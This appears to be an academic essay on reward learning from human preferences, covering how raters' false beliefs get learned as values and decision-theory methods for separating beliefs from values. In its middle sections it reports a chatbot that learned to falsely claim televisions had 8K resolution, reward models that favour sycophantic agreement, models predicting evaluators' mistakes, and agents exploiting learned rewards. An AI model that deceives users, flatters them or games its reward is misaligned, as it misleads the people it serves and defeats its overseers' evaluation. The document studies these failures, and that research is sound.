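Suppose a fruit grower trains a robot by comparing clips of its work in her orchard. A surviving crop is worth 10 to her, a lost crop is worth nothing, and spraying the trees costs 1. She believes the crop has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the robot sprays and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. In fact, the spray kills the bees that pollinate the trees, so spraying lowers the chance to 40 per cent.

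If she knew this, she would want the robot to leave the trees alone. A robot that had learned only her values would stop spraying as soon as it found out about the bees. But if the learner has made her belief part of the reward, the robot will keep spraying even after it finds out.

### How the belief enters the reward

Suppose the grower scores decisions by their advantage. Let $\tilde p$ be her world model, and let $\tilde V$ be the value of each state under the best play in the world she imagines. Her score for an action is then

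$$\tilde A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s') - \tilde V(s).$$

A learner that assumes partial return will take these scores for rewards. To see how they work in the real world, we can add and subtract an average that uses the true probabilities $p$:

$$\tilde A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Big[\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s') - \tilde V(s)\Big] + \sum_{s'}\big[\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\tilde V(s').$$

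The part in large brackets is potential shaping, averaged over what really happens next, so it doesn't change which policy is best, even though $\tilde V$ is wrong. The last sum is zero wherever the grower's beliefs are right. Where they are wrong, it adds to the robot's reward the difference between the result she expects and the result the robot will get on average.

She expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from spraying and 5 from not spraying, so $\tilde V$ is 8 before the decision.

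| Action | True reward | Shaping | Error | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | −1 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 |
| Don't spray | 0 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 | −3 |

The robot sprays because of the error. Without it, spraying would score −5 and the robot would correctly leave the trees alone. The harvest doesn't correct the error, because there is nothing left to decide once the crop has survived or failed, so the advantage is 0 in both cases. The robot gets a total of 0 for spraying and losing the crop, and −3 for not spraying and saving it.

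*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, an agent can do no better than to take an action with that reward at every step. When advantages are measured against the best play, the highest advantage in every state is 0 by definition. The paper applies the result to correct advantages, but the proof doesn't depend on what follows an action, so it also covers the grower's mistaken ones. Her robot will therefore do what she would have told it to do in every state, whatever the results.

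Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner assuming cumulative advantage does no better, which is why the robot in the treasure grid pushed against the wall forever.

The same thing can happen without any false belief if the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward for a state and action contains the value of the next state, so the shaping can change the optimal policy if the action starts to lead to a different state. We can think of a rater with false beliefs as training the agent in an imaginary environment and then deploying it in the real one.

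Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same best policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. They prove that a reward that is disentangled for all possible transitions can depend only on the current state. Advantages also depend on the action, so they aren't disentangled in this sense. But a reward that depends only on the state isn't necessarily safe, because a value function also depends only on the state.

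### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues study learners that reward an agent for being in states from which the rater expects future reward. They say that a learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a weighted average of the two:

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s), \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

Here $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's long-run average reward. The weight $\beta$ is the *degree of conflation*. When $\beta = 1$, value completely replaces the reward.

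Their main example has three states: the *common state*, with a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1, and the *terminal goal*, with a large reward $M$. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays where it was. If it moves from the instrumental goal, it always reaches the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state.

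The rater wants the agent to keep moving. If $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, each round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step at each goal, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The average reward is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{19}{102} \approx 0.186.$$

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. We need the value of each state to see when a distorted reward would lead the agent to do this. In the table, the common state has a value of 0 and the degree of conflation is 0.1.

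| State | True reward | Value | Distorted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

Staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.96 per step under the distorted reward, while moving earns 0.21, so the trained agent stays. Over 1,020 steps, it loses 1,020 points under the true reward, while the intended policy would have gained about 190. With these numbers, any degree of conflation above about 0.061 leads to this result.

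The first theorem generalises the example. However small the degree of conflation, as long as it doesn't shrink towards zero, the agent will choose the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If $M$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/10,000, a degree of 0.0011 is enough. A larger prize raises the value of the state just before it, and the agent can stay in that state for as long as it likes but can collect the prize only rarely.

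The second theorem shows how ordinary reward learning can produce this distortion. Suppose a rater uses bootstrapped return to compare single steps from the same state. The reward in the starting state cancels, so the answers depend only on the values of the two states reached. A learner that assumes partial return has to fit these answers with rewards. If the comparisons link all the states, the only rewards that fit are the rater's values plus a constant. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

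The third theorem applies this to the three states, with a rater whose value estimates are exactly right. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the trained agent stays at the instrumental goal if $M$ is greater than $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. When $\varepsilon = 1/100$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough.

This harm can occur even when the rater's belief is true. The rater is right that the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, but the learner mistakes this belief for a liking for the instrumental goal itself. Correct advantages are safe because they subtract the value of the state the agent starts from. Shaping with $V_*$ would give the agent 18.63 for reaching the instrumental goal but nothing more for staying there. If $V_*$ is used as the reward, the agent gets 18.63 for every step it stays there.

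Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in any environment that contains two kinds of states. The first kind has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. The second kind has a high value and the agent can visit it often, but its reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and it can earn nothing more. The agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. In Private Eye, another agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, so Marklund and colleagues think its reward model may have had a different fault, rewarding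 the agent for almost catching him.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, and then for longer. If a learned reward function rewards each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI therapist earns the most reward by never moving on to longer periods. They expect that a company would notice this and fix it, but that the therapist might then find another intermediate goal to repeat.

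The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The example also assumes that the agent can wait at the instrumental goal forever. If the task ended after a few steps, waiting there would do less damage.

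### Rater errors in language models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from customers who have to guess how their purchase will turn out. In their simulated shop, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings customers gave right after the conversation, and another from ratings they gave after finding out whether the product met their requirement.

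To train the chatbots, the researchers used a language model to play the customer and collected 10,000 comparisons for each task. As a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose but their true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. They then had 200 people shop with the finished chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
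|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

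Unlike the grower, who was wrong about the spray before she had a robot, these customers got their false beliefs from the chatbot, so the error can grow during training, as it does in deceptive inflation. The study shows that the result harms real people, but not that their own ratings would have produced it, because a language model supplied the ratings used in training. The damage outside the shop was also small. On questions that test whether models make things up, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained on later ratings 0.50.

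In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for similar errors in existing reward models, which score a language model's answers. They added a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

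Training can make a small preference for agreement much stronger. In the standard setup, the trained model produces an answer $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\kappa r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\kappa$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose 30 per cent of the original model's answers agree with the user, and agreement adds 1 to the reward. With $\kappa = 1$, the share rises to 54 per cent, and with $\kappa = 3$ to 90 per cent. Shapira and colleagues tested a simpler way of using the reward, which is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The more answers they generated, the more often the winner agreed with the user on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and the less often it did so on the others.

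Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement either because they share the user's misconception or because they know better but prefer an answer that sounds supportive. The reward model has learned a mistaken belief as a value only in the first case, and its scores don't show which case it is. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the misconception.

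A capable model can also learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls these mistakes *learnable* if the model's best estimate of the truth differs from its best estimate of what the evaluator will think is true. If the model is rewarded only when its answer matches the evaluator's, it does best by giving the answer it predicts the evaluator will give, even when its estimate of the truth is different.

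### When the error does little harm

The grower's advantages would do no harm if her beliefs were true and the orchard didn't change. Some false beliefs are harmless too. She believes spraying gives the crop a 90 per cent chance. If the true figure were 70 per cent, spraying would be worth 6 and leaving the trees alone 5, so her plan would still be the best.

In practice, a learner only approximates the rater's advantages. Knox and colleagues show that the errors don't matter as long as the best learned advantage in every state is exactly 0 and they don't change which actions the agent picks. Otherwise, the danger comes from loops, which are paths that start and end in the same state. Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms, and the learner estimates the advantage of each move as 0.1 when it is really 0 or less. The agent can then earn 0.2 per round trip forever, and may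 never finish its task.

Adding a constant to the reward does no harm in a task that never ends. Expectations also do no harm if they cancel out, either because both clips end in the same state or because the expectations enter the reward as potential shaping.

An error also does the most damage only when the agent can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which automatic checkers, rather than people, graded a language model's answers to maths and programming problems. In one, some faulty programs passed the tests. This inflated the reward during training but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. In another, the reference answers included mistakes the model itself tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all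 of them were.

Even errors that behave like noise can do harm if there are too many of them. In the same review, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. These figures probably don't apply directly to people comparing clips, because there may be no correct answer to measure their accuracy against.

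### When a value looks like a mistake

A learner can also make the opposite error and mistake a real value for a false belief. In the earlier example, a rater scored a clip of a swerving car 4 points lower because the swerve suggested a later crash. A different rater might take off the same 4 points because swerving makes them carsick. If the learner attributes those points to an exaggerated fear of crashes, the learner will correct the supposed mistake, and the car will swerve whenever this saves a little time.

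A rater with a mistaken belief can give the same scores as a rater with different values. An algorithm that attributes scores to mistaken beliefs more often will therefore learn fewer mistaken beliefs as values, but it will also treat more real values as mistaken beliefs. It could even explain away every judgment that differs from its own output, since some set of mistaken beliefs will fit any scores.

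Developers already run this risk when they clean their data. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons, then reversed every comparison that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and 20 per cent in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The researchers treated the new labels as correct. A language model trained on them improved more over its starting point than one trained on the original labels, and the researchers concluded that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

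The higher win rate doesn't show which of the reversed labels were mistakes. Suppose 80 per cent of raters like short summaries and 20 per cent like detailed ones. A reward model trained without rater identities will learn that short summaries are better, and this procedure will then reverse the labels of everyone who likes detail, even though none of them had made a mistake.

A result in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) may partly reflect this problem. Its developers relabelled comparisons using language models and human checks. The new labels matched the original human ones 87 per cent of the time for objective preferences, but only 77 per cent for subjective ones. Some of the extra disagreement may come from carelessness, but when two labels differ because of taste, the new label doesn't correct a mistake in the original.

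The researchers' rule for what counts as a mistake is sometimes open to question. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines how people judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. In most tests, however, people's overall labels were closer to the average of the sentence-level judgments than to the lowest one. Manual checks confirmed that some texts with positive labels contained real errors.

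A rater who missed the bad sentence had a false belief about the text, and we should correct the label. But a rater who noticed it and still thought the text was good enough overall was expressing a value, or perhaps answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Lowering that rater's label would replace their standard with ours.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model for separating errors from differences in values. It treats each label as a noisy measurement of a true label, but allows the true label to differ between people when the task involves values. An error is then a departure from what that person would really think, rather than from what most people think. This definition suits our purpose, but applying it requires evidence about each person.

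The majority of raters can also be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research that treats disagreement between raters as information, including a finding that models that preserve individual perspectives can do better on subjective tasks than models of the majority vote. The paper also suggests, but does not test, that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. If so, agreement between raters would not show that their shared judgment was sound.

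The opposite error may be harder for the person to correct. The grower's robot at least does what she asked, and she may change her mind about the spray after a few bad harvests. An agent that treats her as confused acts against her stated wishes, and nothing she says can correct it if it also treats her complaints as signs of confusion.

### Whether to correct a preference that rests on a false belief

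The case for correcting such preferences is that people hold them for the sake of something else. The grower sprays only because she wants apples, so a robot that stops spraying serves her better by her own standards. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite psychological research showing that people often keep a goal while switching between ways of pursuing it. They also note that public health campaigns treat habits that come from misinformation or addiction as legitimate targets for change.

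Deferring to a preference isn't always neutral either. The customers who bought the wrong television wanted it because the chatbot had misled them. If the chatbot then recommended the same television because customers preferred it, it would be deferring to its own influence rather than to their judgment.

One objection is that a means can turn into an end. Someone who took up running for their health may now love it, and would keep running even if they learned that it didn't improve their health. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A learner could therefore correctly identify why a preference began and still be wrong about why the person has it now.

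There may also be no single answer to what a person would want if they knew the facts. Kanwal and Tran mention the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures give the same information. An agent that predicts what a person would want if informed has to assume a particular way of informing them, and this choice could decide the result. Kanwal and Tran therefore want changes in people's preferences to rest on accurate beliefs, be protected against manipulation, and be endorsed by the person on reflection.

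The agent may also be wrong about the facts. People often care about making their own decisions, including bad ones. If the grower does, her true reward function includes a penalty for being overruled, and a robot that ignores this penalty has misunderstood her values while correcting her beliefs. Kanwal and Tran point out that in accounts of informed consent in medicine, the right to decide depends on whether a patient is capable of deciding and whether coercion or illness has distorted the choice. By that test, a person does not lose the right to decide just by being mistaken.

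These objections count more against overriding someone than against telling them the facts. The robot could explain about the bees and let the grower decide. But an agent can't stop to discuss every choice, and when it can't, it has to weigh the two errors against each other.

Suppose Nora always prefers clips in which her car takes a 50-minute country road to clips in which it takes a 30-minute motorway. She may wrongly believe that the motorway is jammed and takes an hour, in which case following her preference wastes 20 minutes per trip. Or she may know that the motorway takes 30 minutes and dislike it. If she would accept a trip up to 25 minutes longer to avoid the motorway, taking it leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 5 minutes, so the car should take it if the probability that she is mistaken is above 20 per cent. If she would accept a trip up to two hours longer, taking the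 motorway leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 100 minutes, and the probability should be above 83 per cent.

Her choices show only that the dislike, if it is real, is worth more than 20 minutes, and they set no upper limit on it. When several reward functions fit the data and we have no probabilities for them, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest. That loss is 20 minutes for the country road. It is smaller for the motorway only if we can rule out a dislike worth more than 40 minutes. Her choices don't rule that out, so under this rule the car should do what Nora prefers.

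The rule doesn't always favour deference. If someone refuses an antibiotic because they wrongly think they are allergic to it, following their preference could kill them. If they refuse it for a reason that matters deeply to them, giving it to them anyway could be a terrible wrong. If we can't tell which reason applies, either choice could lead to a very large loss. Lazzati and Metelli take the largest possible loss for each choice and use the smallest of these to measure how badly the available feedback fits the decision. When it is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback where possible, and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

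## What further evidence separates beliefs from values

More answers of the same kind wouldn't show whether Nora dislikes the motorway or wrongly thinks it is jammed. We need evidence that would differ depending on which is true. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people leave them off because they are uncomfortable, the government should get manufacturers to redesign them. If people leave them off because they think only reckless drivers have accidents, it should tell them about the risks. The government can't work out which measure to take by watching people drive, because both groups leave their belts undone.

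### Comparing prizes across states

Mr. Smith's bets didn't reveal his beliefs because nobody knew how much more or less he would value money if his wife died than if she lived. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, propose finding this out separately. Their decision-maker ranks *prize-state lotteries*, which assign a probability to each combination of a prize and a state of the world. These probabilities are given, so the person's own beliefs about the state don't affect the ranking.

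Their example is a football fan who can go to the stadium or watch the game on television. If the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain, going to the stadium means a 15 per cent chance of sitting in the rain and an 85 per cent chance of sitting in good weather. The fan can compare this gamble with staying at home before hearing the forecast, and may decide to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 per cent.

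To see how such comparisons reveal beliefs, take the version of Mr. Smith who would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death and who thinks the operation has an even chance. Suppose her recovery is worth as much to him as a million dollars would be if she lived. An observer can then work out his beliefs in three steps:

1. The observer offers him ordinary bets and finds that a dollar paid if the operation succeeds counts twice as much as a dollar paid if it fails. Each of these weights is a probability multiplied by the worth of a dollar.
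2. The observer asks him to compare prizes combined with states. He is indifferent between "she has recovered and I get nothing" and "she has died and I get $2,000,000". He is also indifferent between "she has recovered and I get $100" and "she has died and I get $2,000,200". An extra $200 after her death therefore matches an extra $100 after her recovery, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies.
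3. The observer divides the weights, 2 and 1, by the worth of a dollar in each state, 1 and ½. The results are equal, so he gives success a probability of 0.5. Savage's method gave 2/3.

In general, let $w(x,s)$ be the weight of prize $x$ in state $s$ from the ordinary bets, and $u(x,s)$ its utility from the prize-state lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler prove that

$$w(x,s) = c(s)\,u(x,s) + d(s), \qquad p(s) = \frac{c(s)}{\sum_t c(t)}.$$

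The proof requires a *consistency axiom*. Within any state that the person thinks has some chance of occurring, they must rank prizes the same way in the hypothetical lotteries as in the ordinary bets.

The method also separates the devastated husband from one who is certain that the operation will succeed. Neither will pay for a bet on failure. But if the observer asks them to imagine that the operation has failed, the certain husband would still rather have $100 than nothing, while the devastated one wouldn't care. As Baccelli notes, the observer still doesn't know what probability the devastated husband assigns to failure, but can at least tell that this information is missing.

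Karni and Schmeidler admit that some of these comparisons are hard to imagine as real choices. The football fan has to rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against watching at home in sunshine, but no one can choose the weather. They reply that people sometimes choose between different probabilities, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. Baccelli calls the most extreme comparisons "impossible choices", because Mrs. Smith's death and her survival would both have to be certain at once. These comparisons are still less strange than Savage's constant acts, since neither option contradicts itself.

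Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require less evidence. They use only the person's preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities, such as the 15 per cent chance of rain, so the fan never has to compare a wet day with a dry one. But Baccelli points out that these preferences don't identify beliefs uniquely, because the rescaling argument applies again. A fan who secretly assumed a 30 per cent chance instead, and whose utilities differed to match, would make the same choices.

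### Acts that influence the state

Jacques Drèze looked for the missing comparison in cases where people can affect what happens, such as an archer shooting at a target. If someone offers the archer $100 for missing, he may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is, but the point at which he starts missing on purpose is informative.

Suppose hitting the target is worth as much to the archer as $20, and money is worth half as much to him after a miss. If a hit pays nothing, he will stop trying to hit once a miss pays more than $40. If a hit pays $100, he will stop once a miss pays more than $240. So an extra $200 after a miss offsets an extra $100 after a hit. The archer makes this comparison by choosing whether to try to hit, whereas Mr. Smith had to imagine it. In Drèze's theory, we don't have to see the archer aim. If a coin will decide which bet he holds,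 he will want to know the result before he shoots, unless it wouldn't change what he tries to do.

Drèze and Rustichini show that such choices identify the probabilities fully only if the person has enough control over them. The archer only needs to be able to change his chance of hitting. With many possible states, a person would have to be able to shift their probabilities in every direction. When that isn't possible, Drèze and Rustichini again recommend using hypothetical preferences. Baccelli (2019) argues that influence over the state is not sufficient in general. This approach also doesn't work for Mr. Smith, who can't affect the operation.

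### Responses to new information

Seeing what a person chooses after they learn that an event has occurred doesn't separate their beliefs from their values, because two descriptions of the person can give them different updated beliefs and still imply the same choices. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) comes closer by using how often a person makes each choice under two amounts of information, one strictly greater than the other.

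The rain example shows why frequencies can help. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.5, and a forecast raises it to 0.8 on half of all days and lowers it to 0.2 on the others. An observer who wrongly triples the weight of rain can still explain every choice, but infers different probabilities of rain.

| Description | Before the forecast | After a dry forecast | After a wet forecast | Average after |
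|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight of rain tripled | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs a person expects to hold after a forecast must average to the belief they hold before it. Only the correct description meets this condition, which rules out every other rescaling.

The calculation assumes that each forecast comes as often as the person expects. If wet forecasts came on only three days in ten, the person's updated beliefs would average 0.38, and the observer would reject the correct description. This kind of evidence therefore works better for someone whose beliefs match the real frequencies than for a rater with a false belief. It may also require a lot of data, as *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) points out.

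### Betting on something else

Tsakas proposes a different solution, letting people bet on a related event that they don't care about. He illustrates the problem with a paralysed man who may or may not recover within a year. The man's wife wouldn't mind either way whether she paid $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both cases, this would mean she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. But she would value money more if he recovered and they could enjoy it together.

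Suppose the man takes part in a trial of a new drug, and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets on *that* are reliable. She gives the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. These have to average out to the known figure of 0.5, and if $q$ is her overall probability of recovery, then

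$$0.8\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.5,$$

so $q = 0.25$. We can now fill in her probability for each combination:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| He got the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| He got the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

She thinks the placebo does nothing, so her probability that he recovers without the trial is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Her insurance choice then implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

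The method uses only ordinary bets, but it relies on assumptions that bets can't confirm. The wife must not care about the drug for its own sake, as she might if it had side effects. She must also accept the even odds and think the placebo makes no difference. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Small errors can also change the answer substantially. If the wife had said 0.45 instead of 0.4, her probability of recovery would have come out at 0.06.

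### People without an exact probability

All these methods assume that a person has one probability for each state. Mononen shows that identification can be easier when a person has a range of probabilities instead. Suppose a woman thinks her chance of injury is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and judges each insurance contract using the probability in that range that makes it look worst. As long as an injury would leave her worse off, she uses 0.3. If a contract paid so much that she would be better off injured, she would use 0.1. Her willingness to pay for more cover therefore drops suddenly at the payout that makes injury and health equally good for her. If we find this point at several levels of wealth, we can compare how much money is worth to her in the two states.

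Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case" because this kind of uncertainty about every relevant state is enough to remove it. But if someone has an exact probability of 0.2, the amount they will pay doesn't change suddenly like this. Researchers would also have to know which kind of uncertainty a person has. In *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, Hill (2019) develops a model in which beliefs and tastes can both be imprecise while utility varies with the state. Tsakas notes that the identification problem persists in some models outside expected utility.

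### Whether choices can be enough

Baccelli (2015) argued that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the person can't influence the state. One of his arguments is that even the standard assumption is about such preferences. The assumption that $50 is worth the same to Mr. Smith in both states means that he is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", but he could never face that choice.

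Baccelli also describes someone who likes money in some states and dislikes it in others, and whose aversion to risk also varies by state. To infer this person's beliefs from ordinary bets, we would have to compare their behaviour across states, but the states have too little in common. He knew of no theorem for deriving a probability in this case without further evidence.

Lu presents his theory as a method based purely on choices. That claim and Mononen's result both seem to contradict Baccelli's thesis. Baccelli changed his view in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), where he argues that choices can sometimes identify beliefs even when the person choosing has no influence over the state, and that models other than expected utility are less vulnerable to the problem than he and others had thought.

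The thesis still holds in a narrower form, since we can't identify someone's beliefs if they have exact probabilities and we see only their bets on the states themselves. We can learn more from choices if the person updates by Bayes' rule on forecasts that come as often as they expect, or if they have no exact probabilities, but not everyone meets these conditions. Tsakas uses only bets, but has to assume what the person doesn't care about.

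Economists have a reason to accept only choices as evidence, because they want to know which beliefs people act on. Trainers of AI agents have already dropped this restriction, since raters who prefer one clip to another are not choosing what will happen to themselves.

### Showing raters a finished clip

If a clip shows the bridge collapsing, Ruth and Carl know which state occurred and don't need to estimate how likely it was, much as Mr. Smith doesn't when the outcome is "she has died and I get $2,000,000." Suppose they compare this clip with one in which the robot arrives safely but with a sure loss of 50. Ruth counts a collapse as a harm of 10, so she prefers the collapse. Carl counts it as 100, so he prefers the sure loss. They disagree here even though they agreed about every choice of route.

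A trainer can measure the harm more exactly by varying the cost. If the harm is known to lie between 0 and 128, and the rater makes no mistakes, seven comparisons that each halve the range will find it to within 1. The unfinished clips then play the same role as Mr. Smith's ordinary bets. Both raters expect a harm of 2 from crossing, so dividing 2 by each rater's measured harm, 10 or 100, gives their probabilities, 0.2 and 0.02.

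Clips let people compare outcomes they could never choose between. Someone can watch one film of a bridge collapsing and another of it holding, and say which is worse. We still need something like Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom, which here means assuming that Ruth cares about the same things when she watches a clip as when she judges a route. She might, for example, care less about a simulated robot in a river than a real one, and then the assumption would be false.

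The method also fails if raters judge decisions instead of outcomes. Ruth and Carl both think that crossing the bridge carries an expected harm of 2. If they judge whether the robot chose sensibly, both will prefer the clip with the collapse to the one with a harm of 50, and the comparison won't separate their beliefs from their values. A rater may also mix the two kinds of judgment. If Ruth scores the clip halfway between the decision and the outcome, she will count the collapse as 6. A robot that used this figure would cross a bridge with a 12 per cent chance of collapsing, when by her real values it should take the detour.

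A trainer should therefore ask raters which clip they would prefer to have happened, rather than which robot did better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the question affected answers for just some ways of scoring, so raters may also need training. The outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found would help, because it inclines raters to judge what happened.

### Giving clips the same ending

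After a collapse, someone has to rescue the robot and rebuild the bridge. If a clip ends when the robot hits the water, raters will add their own estimates of what comes next. These estimates cancel if both clips end in the same state. Using clips that end in the same state also sped up learning in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation.

This works only if the two clips have the same ending. If both end with the robot back at its depot, but the town has lost its bridge in one of them, the rater's beliefs about life without the bridge would still affect the judgment. That clip would have to continue until the town had a new bridge. The trainer also has to assume that nothing in the clip changes what the rater expects to happen later. A swerve, for example, could make a later crash seem more likely.

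Matching the endings doesn't correct mistakes about what the clip shows. A rater who thinks a hovering robot hand has grasped the ball will also be wrong about the clip's final state.

### Telling raters the odds

Trainers can also show an unfinished clip and state the chance of each thing that could happen next. If Ruth and Carl both accept the engineer's estimate that the bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing, they will still choose different routes. By varying the figure, a trainer can find the highest risk each would accept, as with the football fan. That limit is 10 per cent for Ruth and 1 per cent for Carl, so if the detour counts as a harm of 1, a collapse counts as a harm of 10 for Ruth and 100 for Carl.

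A stated probability replaces only the belief it is about, and only if the rater accepts it. Suppose Ruth thinks the engineers are careless, so she settles on a figure halfway between theirs and her own 20 per cent. If they say the chance of a collapse is 1 per cent, she will use 10.5 per cent and take the detour. A learner that assumed she accepted their figure would conclude that she considers a collapse at least 100 times as bad as the detour, when she considers it only ten times as bad.

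Such problems are easier to avoid when raters can see where the odds come from, for example when a die decides whether the bridge collapses. But stating the odds doesn't guarantee that people will use them. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the risk of the heart operation and still rated the physician's decision by how it turned out.

### Asking raters what they believe

The simplest way to find out what Ruth believes is to ask her how likely the bridge is to collapse. If she says 20 per cent, and we know she expects a harm of 2, we can infer that she counts a collapse as a harm of 10. As Baccelli reports, the decision theorist Robert Nau argues that true probabilities make sense only if we take them as basic and accept what people say about them.

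Economists have preferred bets because people lose nothing by misstating their beliefs, and they have designed payments that reward accurate reports. But Tsakas notes that nearly all of these mechanisms reveal a person's real beliefs only if money is worth the same to them in every state. The version of Carl to whom everything matters more after a collapse thinks a collapse has a 2 per cent chance, but will pay 2 for a ticket that returns 10 if it happens. A trainer who relied on the ticket would conclude that Carl believes the chance is 20 per cent, but if the trainer asked him, Carl would probably say 2 per cent.

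For a rater with a stake in the event, a plain question may therefore be more accurate than a paid one. But people asked a plain question may not have a number in mind, or may make up an answer to justify what they have already chosen. In Wu's experiment, many people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. It seems safer to ask about beliefs before showing the clips, and to ask about events that someone could check, such as a collapse, rather than about danger.

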